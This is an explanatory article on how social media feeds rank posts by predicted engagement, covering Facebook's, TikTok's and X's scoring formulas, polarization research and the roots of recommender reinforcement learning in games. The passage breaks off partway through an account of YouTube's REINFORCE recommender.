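# Engagement-ranking algorithms on social media: their roots in games and reinforcement learning, and their effects on public discourse

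## What a ranked feed does, and the terms used to study it

A social media feed is the scrolling list of posts that a person sees on opening Facebook, Instagram, X, TikTok or YouTube. Early feeds were mostly chronological, showing posts from the accounts a person followed, newest first. Most large platforms now use engagement ranking. Software estimates how likely the user is to click, like, reply to, share or keep watching each available post, combines the estimates into one score, and puts the highest-scoring posts at the top. Engagement is the industry's word for these recorded user actions.

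Platforms usually justify ranking by pointing to the volume of posts. Instagram reported that by 2016 its users were missing 70% of the posts in their feeds. In *Understanding Social Media Recommendation Algorithms* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2023), Arvind Narayanan cites this figure in defense of ranking in general. He argues that platforms rank by engagement, rather than by satisfaction or public benefit, because engagement gives them feedback on every post. A company may care about revenue, or about whether people still use the app next year, but it has no good way to connect such goals to the choice of one post at one moment.

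### From opening the app to retraining the model

According to the description that X (2026) published with the code of its For You feed, when someone opens X, the servers first look up what that person has recently liked, replied to and shared, and whom they follow. The next step, candidate generation, cuts the stock of posts down to a number small enough to examine closely. The candidates are recent posts by followed accounts and posts that a retrieval model finds across the whole platform from accounts the person doesn't follow.

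Meta's *Scaling Instagram Explore recommendations system* (2023) explains how this kind of retrieval works. One neural network turns the user's history into a list of numbers, and a second does the same for each post. Training makes the two lists more alike when similar users tend to engage with similar posts. A post's numbers don't depend on the user, so the servers can compute them in advance and then search for the ones nearest to the user's. Meta's *Instagram Explore AI system*, a notice updated in June 2026, describes the process on Explore, Instagram's page for discovering new accounts. Retrieval fetches up to 1,500 photos and videos, a light model keeps the best 100, and a heavier model orders those.

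Before scoring, X filters out duplicates, old posts, posts the user has already seen, the user's own posts, and anything from blocked or muted accounts. The rest go to the main model, a transformer (the kind of neural network also used in chatbots). For each post, it outputs fifteen probabilities, including the probability that the user will like it, reply, repost it, linger on it, follow its author, block its author or report it. Instagram's list is longer and includes the chance that someone watches more than 95% of a video, or less than three seconds of it. According to Meta's *Ranking and content*, Facebook runs over 100 prediction models, some of which use surveys asking people whether a post was "worth your time".

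According to Narayanan, all these models predict engagement in roughly the same way, from how similar users engaged with similar posts. The predictions are not very good for any one person. On most platforms users engage with fewer than 1% of the posts recommended to them, and on TikTok with a little over 5%. The predictions are much better in the aggregate, where they identify posts that will appeal to very many people, or to a scattered few.

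The system then computes the scores and arranges the feed. X lowers the scores of further posts by the same author and adjusts the scores of posts from strangers. It then sorts the list, keeps the top posts, and makes a last check for spam, violence and deleted posts. Facebook ranks the posts from friends, groups and pages, then mixes in recommended posts and advertisements.

The platform logs what happens as the user scrolls and uses those logs as training data. Meta retrains the Explore models every hour. This creates a loop in which the model learns mostly from posts that an earlier version of it selected. The model also has to account for position. People pay more attention to posts near the top, so a like on the first post is weaker evidence of interest than a like on the sixth.

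Some companies have begun to merge these stages. Kuaishou, a Chinese short-video platform, built a single model that generates recommendations directly from the user's history. The *OneRec Technical Report* (2025) states that the model handled about 25% of requests. A separate reward model guides it, so someone still has to decide what counts as a good recommendation.

### The score

In the ordinary pipeline that decision sits in one line of arithmetic:

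score = sum over all actions of (weight × predicted probability of the action)

In the example below, a friend's holiday photograph and a complaint about a new parking rule are two posts competing for the same slot. The weights and probabilities are invented.

| Action | Weight | Photograph: probability | Photograph: points | Complaint: probability | Complaint: points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Like | 1 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.08 | 0.08 |
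| Reply | 10 | 0.01 | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.50 |
| Share | 5 | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.02 | 0.10 |
| "Not interested" | −20 | 0.001 | −0.02 | 0.01 | −0.20 |
| Score | | | 0.33 | | 0.48 |

The complaint ranks first because the user is more likely to reply to it, although they are less than half as likely to like it and ten times as likely to dismiss it. The platform could reverse the order by changing only the weight of a reply. If it cut that weight from 10 to 1, the photograph would score 0.24 and the complaint 0.03. The two posts would tie at a weight of 6.25.

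The probabilities come from data, but people choose the weights, and Meta describes tuning them as a way to trade one engagement metric against another. Software often searches for the weights, but engineers still decide which metric it should raise and how far the others may fall. In the weights Twitter published in 2023, a like counted half as much as a retweet, and a reply counted many times more than either, according to *What Can We Learn From Twitter's Open Source Algorithm*, from NYU's Center for Social Media and Politics. Such weights don't translate directly into reach. In a second Knight First Amendment Institute piece, Narayanan points out that doubling a post's score need not double its audience, because the audience also depends on how people respond once the post starts to spread.

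### A/B tests and small percentages

Platforms use A/B tests, which are randomized experiments on their own users, to decide whether to keep a new weight or model. One group gets the new version, another keeps the old one, and the company compares what the two groups do. Most large internet companies run many such tests a day, according to *Family learning* (2017), a paper on the statistics of A/B testing.

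*PROMISE* (2026) reports a seven-day test at Kuaishou that gave a new recommendation method to 5% of users, around 20 million people, and compared them with another 5%. Total time in the app rose by 0.121% (95% confidence interval 0.04% to 0.20%), or about four seconds a day for someone who uses it an hour a day.

Engineers there consider this a good result. *CREAD* (2024) reports that production changes at Kwai, another short-video app, raise watch time by only 0.1% to 0.2% on average, and *KuaiFormer* (2024) calls 0.1% a satisfactory contribution given 400 million daily users. If each of those users spent an hour a day in the app, a gain of 0.12% would add 480,000 hours a day. Gains also accumulate, so fifty successive improvements of 0.15% would add nearly 8% if they all held up.

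A week-long test can miss effects that take longer to appear. Narayanan mentions that Facebook found extra notifications raised engagement at first but lowered it over a year. Harm to a whole society is even harder to detect, because it affects both the test group and the control group. If a ranking change made national politics nastier, people in the control group would experience that too, and the difference between the groups could be zero.

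### Reinforcement learning in one small game

The weighted score considers only the next post. Reinforcement learning is a family of methods that instead train a program by trial and error to choose the actions that bring the most reward over time. Many of its terms have direct counterparts in board games. *Learning to Play* (2026) explains that a position in a game corresponds to a state in the mathematics, and a move corresponds to an action.

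In a simple game, a counter starts on square 2 of a row of five squares. Each turn, the player moves it one square left or right. Reaching square 1 earns 1 coin, reaching square 5 earns 10 coins, and either ends the game. The squares between earn nothing. The state is the square the counter is on, the action is the move left or right, and the reward is the number of coins earned that turn. A policy is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each state, such as "on square 2, go right nine times out of ten".

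A player who wants the largest next reward goes left and takes 1 coin. A player who wants the largest total goes right three times and collects nothing, nothing and then 10. Reinforcement learning aims at the total, called the return. Programs commonly shrink later rewards by a discount factor γ between 0 and 1, as *Introduction to Reinforcement Learning* (2024) sets out:

return = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

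The program's designers set γ, which determines how much later rewards count. With γ at 0.9, walking right is worth 0.81 × 10 = 8.1 coins, compared with 1 coin for going left. With γ at 0.3, walking right is worth only 0.9 coins, so going left is better.

The program does not know the payouts when it starts. If an early random move takes it left, it learns that left pays 1 coin. If it then always repeats the best move it knows (exploitation), it will never find the 10 coins. To find them, it must sometimes try moves that look worse (exploration). A bandit problem, named after the slot machine, has the same dilemma in a simpler setting, where each action gives a random reward and doesn't change the situation. *Reinforcement Learning Methods for Neighborhood Selection in Local Search* (2026) makes the same distinction between bandits and problems where an action influences future states and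 rewards.

In a feed, the state is what the platform knows about the user, the action is the post it shows, and the reward is the engagement that follows. Showing an unfamiliar kind of video to find out whether someone likes it is exploration, and Narayanan singles out TikTok for doing a lot of it. Ranking each post only by the predicted response to that post is like grabbing the nearest coin. A recommender trained to maximize total reward, as YouTube's has been in part, also counts what the user does afterwards toward the post's value.

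### Measuring polarization

Much of the research on feeds is about whether they polarize people, and polarization can mean two things. Ideological polarization is how far apart people stand on issues such as taxes, abortion or immigration, or how many hold views near the extremes. Affective polarization is the gap between how people feel about their own party and the other one, which can be wide even among people who agree on most policies.

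Researchers usually measure affective polarization with a feeling thermometer, which asks respondents to rate each party from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm). Someone who gives their own party 75 and the other 20 has a gap of 55. Other questions ask about social distance, such as how comfortable the respondent would be with a friend from the other side. The thermometer gap can narrow because people feel warmer toward the other party or cooler toward their own. *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026) reports both effects among participants with altered feeds in a six-month field experiment with 9,386 people.

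Studies use different scales, so they often report effects in standard deviations (SD), a measure of how widely people's answers spread around the average. If answers follow a bell curve, a gain of 0.5 SD, which is a large effect, would move someone from the middle of the population to about the 69th percentile, while a gain of 0.03 SD would move them to about the 51st. The experiment by Stray and colleagues reduced an index of affective polarization by 0.027 SD, and the thermometer gap, one part of that index, by about 1.5 points. The gap in the United States has grown by about 0.6 points a year over four decades, so the reduction offsets about two and a half years of growth.

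Detecting effects this small requires very large samples. A simple comparison of two groups needs about 63 people in each for an 80% chance of detecting an effect of 0.5 SD, and over 17,000 in each for 0.03 SD, though surveying the same people before and after reduces the number needed. *Semiparametric Estimation of Treatment Effects in Randomized Experiments* (2021) gives an advertising example in which detecting an effect of 35 cents per customer would require 1.4 million customers. If a study of a few hundred people finds no effect on polarization, it has therefore ruled out only a large effect.

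### Compared with what?

Amplification is how much more often people see some content under a ranking algorithm than they would under a stated baseline:

amplification = reach under the algorithm ÷ reach under the baseline

If a set of posts reaches 300 of every 1,000 users with ranked feeds and 200 of every 1,000 with chronological ones, the ratio is 1.5. Twitter could measure this ratio directly because it kept 1% of its users on the chronological timeline when it introduced ranking in 2016, according to Tech Policy Press' *What Will Amplification Mean in Court*.

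The chronological feed is the most common baseline, but it is not neutral. It shows posts from followed accounts, many of which people found through the platform's own rankings, search results and suggestions. Kristian Lum and Tomo Lazovich (2023), in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *The Myth of the Algorithm*, simulated the effect with 100 accounts that have interchangeable interests and a ranking rule that gives a few of them an undeserved boost. Users follow each account they see with a probability of 5%. After 50 rounds, Lum and Lazovich compared the boosted accounts' exposure under the ranking with their exposure under a chronological feed. The ratio was 1, meaning no amplification, however large the boost, because users had by then followed the boosted accounts and saw them in the chronological feed too. If users' earlier follows had been unbiased, a large boost would have produced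 a ratio of about four. The simulation shows that a ratio near 1 is weak evidence of fairness, but it cannot measure the error on an actual platform because, as Lum and Lazovich acknowledge, real people do not follow accounts at random.

Switching to a chronological feed also removes posts from strangers, so it changes the supply of posts as well as their order. An experiment can also compare the platform's ranking with a different ranking, as Stray and colleagues did, or compare using the app with not using it. These comparisons measure different effects. A platform's ranking might be no worse than a chronological feed on some measure even if the app as a whole does considerable damage, or the reverse.

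Researchers cannot scale the result of one comparison up or down to predict the result of another. *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (2026) describes a campaign on a video platform that altered at most one in 400 recommendations and still raised total usage by about 2% in the week it ran. Earlier experiments made far more drastic changes, deactivating people's Facebook accounts or giving them chronological feeds, and cut usage and engagement by roughly 20% to 50%.

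Stray, Thorburn and Bengani (2023) argue in *Making Amplification Measurable* that every claim of amplification should specify the content, the baseline and the time span, measure what people saw rather than what they clicked, and hold user behavior constant. They concede that the last condition is hard to meet. Users in some experiments took three to six months to adapt to a new algorithm, and publishers change their posts to suit the algorithm. If researchers switch a volunteer to a chronological feed for a few weeks, the volunteer still reads posts by people who are writing for the ranked feed.

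## How platforms came to rank by predicted engagement

Early recommender systems predicted how much people would say they liked something. Over about twenty years, companies switched to predicting what people would do. Each kind of source on this change has limits. Engineering papers describe systems that companies were running, but the companies chose what to disclose. Leaked files show what employees told each other, which is not always what management decided. Released code shows how a platform computes scores only if the published version is the one in use.

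### From ratings to behavior

Collaborative filtering recommends items to a person on the basis of what other people with similar tastes thought of them. Paul Resnick and colleagues described an early version in *GroupLens* (1994). They built it for Usenet, a network of online discussion groups with far more messages than anyone could read. Readers rated articles from 1 to 5, and the software calculated how closely each pair of readers had agreed in the past, as a correlation between −1 and 1. It then predicted the rating that a reader would give to a new article:

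predicted rating = reader's average + Σ(correlation × other reader's deviation) ÷ Σ|correlation|

The deviation is how far the other reader rated this article above or below their own average. Suppose a reader's average is 3, and two others each rated the article one point above their own averages. If the first reader's correlation is 0.8 with one and −0.4 with the other, the prediction is 3 + (0.8 − 0.4) ÷ 1.2, or about 3.3. The second person's above-average rating lowers the prediction because the negative correlation means the two usually disagree.

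Most people don't bother to rate things. In a 1997 follow-up, Joseph Konstan and colleagues reported that predictions based on how long people spent reading an article were nearly as accurate as those based on their ratings. But the field kept working mainly on ratings for another decade, and the Netflix Prize was the high point of that work.

In October 2006 Netflix, which then rented DVDs by post, released about 100 million ratings that 480,000 customers had given to 17,770 films. It offered $1 million to anyone who could predict ratings it had not released with 10% less error than its own software, whose typical error was about 0.95 stars. A team called BellKor's Pragmatic Chaos won in 2009 by blending hundreds of models, which cut the error by 10.06%. The most useful single technique was matrix factorization, which learns a short list of numbers for each customer and each film and predicts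 a high rating where the two lists match. The retrieval models that now search for posts on Instagram and X use the same idea.

Netflix never used the winning blend. Xavier Amatriain and Justin Basilico, who worked on its recommendations, explained in *Netflix Recommendations* (2012) that the company had adopted two methods from an earlier stage of the contest and judged that the remaining gain in accuracy didn't justify the engineering work. Netflix had also moved to streaming, which let it see what people played and when they stopped.

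Yifan Hu, Yehuda Koren and Chris Volinsky had already adapted matrix factorization to such data in *Collaborative Filtering for Implicit Feedback Datasets* (2008), using records from about 300,000 television set-top boxes. Koren and Volinsky were also on the winning Netflix team. Their method treats any viewing of a program as a preference of 1 and no viewing as a preference of 0, and attaches a level of confidence to each:

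confidence = 1 + α × amount watched

Someone who has watched a series many times therefore influences the model much more than someone who saw half an episode. The three researchers acknowledged that a television may be on while the viewer is asleep, and that a person who never watched a program may not know it exists. Viewing records also have no equivalent of the low ratings in the Netflix data, which showed that someone disliked a film.

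### EdgeRank

Facebook launched News Feed in September 2006. At its developer conference in April 2010, its engineers showed the formula behind the feed, which they called EdgeRank. An "edge" was any action connected to a post, such as creating it, liking it, commenting on it or tagging someone in it:

score = sum over edges of (affinity × weight × time decay)

Affinity was higher if the viewer often interacted with the person who created the edge. Weight depended on the kind of action, with a comment counting more than a like. Time decay reduced the value of old edges. A close friend's comment from an hour ago could lift a post above a newer one that only an acquaintance had liked.

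EdgeRank is known from that talk and from reporters' accounts of it. Facebook did not publish the values, so the formula is good evidence of the design but can't be used to recompute anyone's feed. As the engineers presented it, the formula added up actions that had already happened. By August 2013 Lars Backstrom, who ran the engineering of News Feed ranking, was telling reporters that the company had dropped the name and now had a machine-learned system that used close to 100,000 factors. Facebook said then that about 1,500 stories were eligible to appear on an average visit. Affinity, type of action and age remained as inputs to models that predicted the viewer's response.

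### From clicks to watch time at YouTube

YouTube initially designed its recommender to maximize clicks and views, which rewarded misleading titles and thumbnails. In 2012 the company began to favor videos that kept people watching. Cristos Goodrow, an engineering executive there, wrote in 2021 that views immediately fell by 20%. This is the company's own account, but a drop would be expected if YouTube recommended fewer videos that people open and quickly abandon.

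The best technical record of the new goal is *Deep Neural Networks for YouTube Recommendations* (2016), by the Google engineers Paul Covington, Jay Adams and Emre Sargin. The paper describes one neural network that picks hundreds of candidate videos and a second that ranks them, mostly by how long a user is expected to watch each time YouTube shows a video.

They obtained that estimate by altering a standard model for predicting clicks. Normally, such a model learns the odds of a click, meaning the number of showings that led to a click divided by the number that did not. Covington and his colleagues made each clicked showing count in proportion to the time the person then watched, and left each unclicked showing with a weight of one. The model therefore learned

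odds = total watch time ÷ number of unclicked showings

These odds are close to the average watch time per showing because most showings don't lead to a click. Suppose YouTube has shown two videos 1,000 times each. The first gets 20 clicks, and people who click watch for an average of 10 minutes, so its odds are 200 ÷ 980, or about 0.20. The second has a sensational thumbnail that gets 60 clicks, but people leave after a minute, so its odds are 60 ÷ 940, or about 0.06. The second video therefore ranks first by clicks but well behind by watch time.

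YouTube had data from thumbs-up buttons and surveys, but it trained the candidate model on completed views because there were far more of them. Later YouTube systems also predicted satisfaction, and some used reinforcement learning.

Twitter was the last large text-based network to stop showing posts in strict time order. In February 2016 it introduced a timeline that put selected tweets from followed accounts at the top, and within weeks it made this the default. Two Twitter engineers, Nicolas Koumchatzky and Anton Andryeyev, explained in 2017 that a neural network scored each tweet by how likely the user was to engage with it, based on the tweet, its author and the user's past behavior.

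### Meaningful social interactions

On January 11, 2018, Mark Zuckerberg announced that the goal of Facebook's product teams would change from helping people find relevant content to encouraging "more meaningful social interactions". Facebook would rank posts that started conversations between friends and family higher, and videos and articles that people consumed passively lower. Zuckerberg cited research linking contact with friends to wellbeing and warned that time spent on Facebook would fall.

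Internal memos gave a further reason. Frances Haugen, a former product manager, copied thousands of pages of company files, and *The Wall Street Journal* began to report on them in September 2021. According to the *Journal*, comments, likes and reshares had declined during 2017, and staff hoped that the new goal would reverse this. The files also contained the point system that defined a meaningful interaction:

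| Interaction | Points |
|---|---|
| Like | 1 |
| Emoji reaction, or reshare without added text | 5 |
| Substantial comment, message, or reshare with text | 30 |

Facebook then adjusted the points for how close the two people were. Before this adjustment, four long comments were worth more than 100 likes, whether the commenters were congratulating someone or insulting each other. Facebook also ranked posts partly by how much interaction it predicted they would cause after friends reshared them.

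Facebook's researchers soon reported side effects. They wrote in one internal memo that "misinformation, toxicity, and violent content are inordinately prevalent among reshares". Political parties in several European countries told the company that the change had pushed them toward attacks. One Polish party's social media team estimated that its posts had gone from an even mix of positive and negative to 80% negative. Nobody had counted the posts, but party staff had little reason to invent a story that made them look bad.

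*The Washington Post* used the same files to trace how Facebook changed the weight of the angry-face reaction. Facebook began counting each emoji reaction as five likes in 2017 and lowered all of them to four in 2018. In 2019 its data scientists found that posts with many angry reactions were disproportionately likely to contain misinformation, toxicity or low-quality news. The company cut the angry reaction's weight to zero in September 2020. Its data scientists then found that people saw less misinformation and less disturbing content, and that their activity on Facebook did not drop.

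The company was slower to give up the prediction about reshares. In the spring of 2020 it removed that prediction for posts about civic matters and health. Employees proposed extending the change to other posts, but one wrote after a meeting that Zuckerberg would not support this if it meant a material loss of meaningful social interactions. In August 2021, shortly before the *Journal*'s articles, Facebook announced that it would give less weight to predicted comments and shares when ranking political posts.

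Facebook's spokesman Andy Stone told the *Journal* that a ranking change was not the source of the world's divisions, some of which had been growing for decades. Zuckerberg called the idea that the company promoted anger for profit "deeply illogical", arguing that advertisers don't want to appear beside angry content. In these replies, neither man disputed the point values or the internal findings. The files are strong evidence that Facebook's staff linked the weights to worse content and that changing one weight helped. They don't show whether the 2018 change made users more polarized, which the company's researchers had not measured in these studies.

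### TikTok

Facebook's 2018 formula relied on friends commenting on each other's posts. TikTok, which the Chinese company ByteDance launched outside China in 2017, could rank videos without this activity. Its main feed shows one full-screen video at a time, so the user's decision to stay, rewatch or swipe away is a response to that video. When a page shows several posts, the software has to estimate which one the user is looking at.

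In June 2020 TikTok published a description of its feed. In its examples, finishing a longer video was a strong signal, and being in the same country as the creator was a weak one. TikTok also said that a creator's follower count was not a direct factor. A person who follows nobody can therefore have a personalized feed after watching a few dozen videos, and an unknown creator's video can reach millions.

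TikTok's engineers in Beijing wrote a document to explain the algorithm to nontechnical employees, and Ben Smith reported on a leaked copy in *The New York Times* in December 2021. It contained a simplified formula:

score = P(like) × V(like) + P(comment) × V(comment) + E(playtime) × V(playtime) + P(play) × V(play)

P is a predicted probability, E is an expected amount, and V is the value the company assigns. The main goals in the document were bringing users back and keeping them watching. The document did not include the values of V, so the formula alone doesn't prove that playtime outweighs likes. TikTok's public description of its signals and the design of the app both suggest that playtime does outweigh them.

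### Twitter's code in 2023

Twitter published much of its recommendation code on March 31, 2023, five months after Elon Musk bought the company. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter showed us its algorithm. What does it tell us?*, Narayanan points out that no major social media platform had published its engagement formula before. According to helloai's *X just open sourced its algorithm* (2026), the formula's weights included 75 for a reply that the post's author then engaged with and −369 for a report.

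Engineers had added a large collection of parts around the formula over a decade. X, as Twitter has been called since July 2023, lists some of them in its guide to the repository: a model of how likely two users are to interact, a reputation score for each account, and a program that sorts users into communities. The ranking model used the outputs of such parts as features, which are numbers engineers had designed to help it. About half of the posts came from a search of followed accounts.

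The code also contained labels for posts by Musk, by Democrats and by Republicans. Twitter's engineers said they used the labels only to collect statistics, and the company quickly deleted them. Outsiders couldn't test that explanation by running the system because, as NYU's Center for Social Media and Politics noted, the trained model and data were missing.

### The Grok-based ranker of 2026

On January 10, 2026, Musk promised to publish X's new algorithm within seven days and update it monthly, according to PPC Land's *X's algorithm source code drops* (2026). The code appeared on January 20. A transformer adapted from Grok-1, an open language model by Musk's company xAI, does most of the ranking. X states that it has removed "every single hand-engineered feature and most heuristics". The new ranker receives the user's recent actions and learns which patterns matter, whereas the old one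 received figures for things like an author's reputation. It scores each post independently of the other candidates.

The January code gave the formula without its weights, so codepointer, in *[x-algorithm] How X Decides What 550 Million Users See* (2026), had to invent some to illustrate it. Quoting a post, codepointer also notes, raises its score whether the user is praising or attacking it.

X added its working weights on August 13, as Antipov (2026), in *Копирование ссылки ценнее лайка в 40 раз*, reported for a Russian security site. Social Media Today, relaying a Business Insider reporter's reading of the code, gives the same figures, apart from rounding:

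| Predicted action | Reported weight, August 2026 |
|---|---|
| Share by copying the link | 20 |
| Reply, quote, or send by direct message | 5 |
| Follow the author | 4 |
| Repost | 1 |
| Like | 0.5 |
| Block the author | −31.2 |
| Tap "Not interested" | −43.2 |
| Mute the author | −58.8 |
| Report | −234 |

Each weight multiplies the predicted chance that a particular viewer will act. Many users instead concluded that one report cancels 468 likes, and X's engineers added a comment to the code the next day to correct this. A report is on average more than a thousand times less likely than a like. If the model gives a viewer a 4% chance of liking a post, a 0.5% chance of replying and a 0.003% chance of reporting it, the like adds 0.020 to the score, the reply adds 0.025, and the report subtracts 0.007.

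The same arithmetic applies to viewing time. *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, an AI-assisted reading of the August code, gives each predicted second of viewing a weight of 0.004. If the model's output is in plain seconds, 125 seconds of expected viewing would add as much as a certain like. Likes are rarely certain, and five seconds would add as much as a 4% chance of one.

That reading also shows that many hand-made rules still apply after the transformer has finished. X has removed the hand-engineered inputs, but its engineers use these rules to decide a good deal about the order of posts. The software multiplies the scores of posts from strangers, and of replies and reposts from followed accounts, by 0.75. An author's second post in a feed keeps 62.5% of its score, the third keeps 43.75%, and later posts keep less, down to a floor of 25%. The software can also lift a post by someone with fewer than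 1,000 followers to around fifteenth place.

One of those rules was a response to angry content. Nikita Bier, X's former head of product, said in August 2026 that the prediction of replies had been the largest cause of "ragebait" in people's feeds, according to 404 Media's *X's Algorithm Feeds Off Ragebait and Impacts Democrats More, Study Finds* (2026). Facebook's researchers had found much the same problem with comments and reshares. Bier said that a "15x boost" to the reply prediction for friends' posts had cut ragebait by an order of magnitude, but he gave no data for the effect. The change looks smaller in *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, which reports that the code adds 15 to the usual reply weight of 5 when two people follow each other, making the weight four times as large.

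X has kept changing the weights. Mick, a user who reads each release with an AI model, reports in the thread *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE* (2026) that by early December the weight for a like had risen to 0.708 and the weight for "Not interested" had gone from −43.2 to −55.72, while a report remained at −234. The first two changes to "Not interested" were each exactly 10%, which suggests that people set them by hand. Mick also describes new labels for posts that fish for replies, which would lose their points for predicted replies. The public code doesn't include the final switch for that rule, so Mick could only guess that it was on. In October, IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Changes X Algorithm Again To Focus on Read Time* (2026) reported Musk's statement that X was developing models to better predict viewing time and whether people finish reading a post, a change similar to one YouTube had made fourteen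 years earlier.

Code of this kind can settle some arguments, such as whether X's formula subtracts a fixed penalty for every report. It can't show which posts the formula favors, because that depends on the probabilities, which come from the trained model. X has released the training code, synthetic data and a small demonstration model. According to *What's missing* (2026), an anonymous guide to the August release, the things X withheld include the production model's learned parameters, the instructions for the AI system that labels posts, and several of the cutoffs for those labels. Gregor Wiedemann, a computational social scientist quoted in the Leibniz Institute for Media Research's *Code of X's Algorithm Published* (2026), considers the new code less transparent than it appears for this reason. In 2023 a reader could search the code for a politician's party, but reading the new code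 wouldn't reveal whether the Grok-based model had learned to favor one party's posts because its users engage with them more.

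## How reinforcement learning moved from games to feeds

The ranking systems described so far rely mainly on supervised learning, in which a program learns from past examples that include the right answer, such as whether a user clicked. YouTube, Facebook and Kuaishou have also used reinforcement learning on live users, sometimes with the same algorithms that mastered games such as backgammon, Go and Atari titles. But much of the theory came from outside games, and the companies had to do without most of what made reinforcement learning work so well in them. The popular account, in which technology companies took game-playing programs and used them to capture people's attention, is therefore only partly right.

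### Where the methods came from

In 1959 Arthur Samuel of IBM described a checkers program that improved by playing against itself. As Rawat (2026), in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics*, explains, it rated each position by adding up features such as piece advantage and mobility, each multiplied by a weight. After every move it compared its new rating with the previous one and adjusted the weights:

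change in weight = step size × (new rating − old rating) × feature

If the program rated one position at 0.4 and the next at 0.6, it had probably underrated the first, so it raised the weights of that position's features. This let it learn without anyone labeling the right moves. Richard Sutton turned the idea into a general method, temporal-difference learning, in 1988. Gerald Tesauro of IBM then used it for TD-Gammon (1992), a neural network that learned backgammon through self-play and came close to the best human players.

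Psychologists had reached a similar rule by watching animals. In 1898 Edward Thorndike shut cats in boxes that opened with a latch. One cat first escaped the simplest box by accident after 160 seconds, but by its 24th attempt it needed only about 6. Thorndike concluded that animals repeat actions that bring satisfaction. In 1972 Robert Rescorla and Allan Wagner proposed a formula for conditioning in which an animal changes its expectation in proportion to how much the outcome surprised it. Rawat points out that this is temporal-difference learning with the discount factor γ at zero, so later rewards don't count.

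Control theory supplied the mathematics of looking ahead. In 1957 Richard Bellman showed that the value of a state can be computed from the values of the states that follow it:

value of a state = the largest, over all actions, of (reward + γ × expected value of the next state)

In the coin game described earlier, square 4 is worth 10 because the next step right pays 10 coins. With γ at 0.9, square 3 is therefore worth 9 and square 2 is worth 8.1. Bandit problems originated in medicine. In 1933, William Thompson asked how to choose between two treatments while still learning which worked better.

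Two algorithms from this period were later used in feeds. Christopher Watkins's Q-learning (1989) estimates the long-term value of each action in each state, so a program can pick the action with the highest estimate. Ronald Williams's REINFORCE (1992) adjusts the policy directly, without estimating these values. The program tries an action, adds up the rewards that follow, and makes the action more likely in proportion to the total. Williams presented it as a general way to train neural networks.

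Games showed what these algorithms could do with enough computing power. In 2015 DeepMind, a London company owned by Google, published a deep Q-network, which combined Q-learning with a large neural network. It learned 49 Atari games from the screen image and the score, and it stored its past moves to learn from them repeatedly. DeepMind's AlphaGo beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in March 2016. AlphaGo had first learned to imitate human players, then played against earlier versions of itself while REINFORCE adjusted the network that proposed moves.

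### Early use in recommendation

Recommendation researchers tried these ideas well before AlphaGo. In 2005, one group published a shopping recommender that treated a customer's visits as a Markov decision process, a problem with states, actions and rewards in which each action affects the next state. In 2007, another group applied Q-learning to website navigation. According to *Reinforcement Learning for Slate-based Recommender Systems* (Ie, Jain and colleagues, 2019), these early systems handled only hundreds of items and a few thousand users.

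Bandits were easier to scale because they ignore the effect of an action on later states. In 2010 Lihong Li and colleagues at Yahoo published a contextual bandit, one that takes the user's characteristics into account, for choosing news articles. News suits this approach because articles go stale before a site can collect much data on them. The program added a bonus for uncertainty to each article's predicted click rate and chose the article with the highest total. It would choose a new article with a predicted rate of 4% and a bonus of 2 points over an established one with a predicted rate of 5% and a bonus of 0.3 points. If readers then ignored the new article, both its prediction and its bonus would shrink.

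*Reinforcement Learning for Recommendations and Search* (Yan, 2021) describes how Yahoo tested the program on old data. The site had shown some users randomly chosen articles. From these records, the researchers kept only the events in which the new program would have chosen the article the user saw. With 20 articles to choose from, that would be about one event in 20, but these events were a fair sample because the articles had been chosen at random. Netflix later used contextual bandits to choose the picture that advertises each film.

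Recommenders based on deep Q-networks followed within a few years of the Atari work. Yan describes versions at the retailer JD, at Microsoft and at ByteDance. JD's engineers made skipped items part of the state, so that the system would respond when customers ignored its recommendations. Microsoft's news recommender rewarded both clicks and return visits to the app, but gave return visits a weight of only 0.05. ByteDance used one network to choose posts and another to decide whether to insert an advertisement, which one, and where.

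### YouTube's REINFORCE recommender

The most detailed account of reinforcement learning on a major platform is Google's *Top-K Off-Policy Correction for a REINFORCE Recommender System* (Chen, Beutel and colleagues, 2019), which describes a system that YouTube was already running. The system was one of many candidate generators, which selected videos for a separate model to rank.

The state is a list of numbers that a neural network computes from the user's history, and the action is one video out of millions. The policy gives each video a probability. A video gets zero reward if the user doesn't click it. Otherwise, the reward depends on what the user does with the video. The system adds up the rewards over the next 4 to 10 hours, discounting later ones.

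Standard REINFORCE learns from actions that the current policy has chosen. YouTube's engineers couldn't work that way, because their data arrived hours late and came from earlier versions of the system and from other recommenders. They needed off-policy learning, which trains a new policy on data that other policies collected. Their update for each video in the logs was

update = (π ÷ β) × K(1 − π)^(K−1) × R × ∇ log π

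R is the total reward, and ∇ log π is the change to the network that would make the video more likely. Ordinary REINFORCE uses only these two terms. In the correction ratio, π is the probability that the new policy recommends the video, and β is the probability that the old policies recommended it. The remaining term accounts for YouTube showing several videos at once.

Chen and colleagues demonstrated the need for the ratio with ten imaginary items. Item 1 pays 1, item 2 pays 2, and so on up to item 10. The old policy favored the poor items and showed item i with probability

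β = (11 − i) ÷ 55

Item 1 therefore appeared in 10 of every 55 records and item 10 in only one. Without the correction, an item's influence depends on its reward multiplied by how often it appears. Item 5 has a reward of 5 and appears six times, for a total of 30, while item 10 has a reward of 10 and appears once, for a total of 10. The totals for all ten items sum to 220, so the new policy gives item 10 a probability of 10/220, or 4.5%, the same as item 1. The average reward rises from 4 under the old policy to 5.5, which is no better than choosing at random.

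The ratio removes this bias. If the new policy starts by giving every item a probability of 10%, a record of item 10 has a weight of 0.10 ÷ (1/55), or 5.5, and a record of item 1 has a weight of 0.55. Each record of item 10 counts ten times as much as a record of item 1, which makes up for there being a tenth as many of them. As training continues, the policy moves all its probability to item 10 and receives a reward of 10 every time.

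The method has no records to reweight if the old policy never showed an item, and it can give a single lucky result an enormous weight if the old policy showed the item very rarely. To limit these weights, YouTube capped them at about 20. When the engineers raised the cap to about 148, viewing time fell by 0.52%.

With the correction ratio alone, the system looks for the single best video. In another simulation, one item paid 10, a second paid 9 and the other eight paid 1. The policy put nearly all its probability on the first and stopped distinguishing the second from the rest, which is a poor result for a page with room for two. The term K(1 − π)^(K−1), where K is the number of videos drawn, fixes this by reducing the update once a video is likely to appear anyway. YouTube set K at 16:

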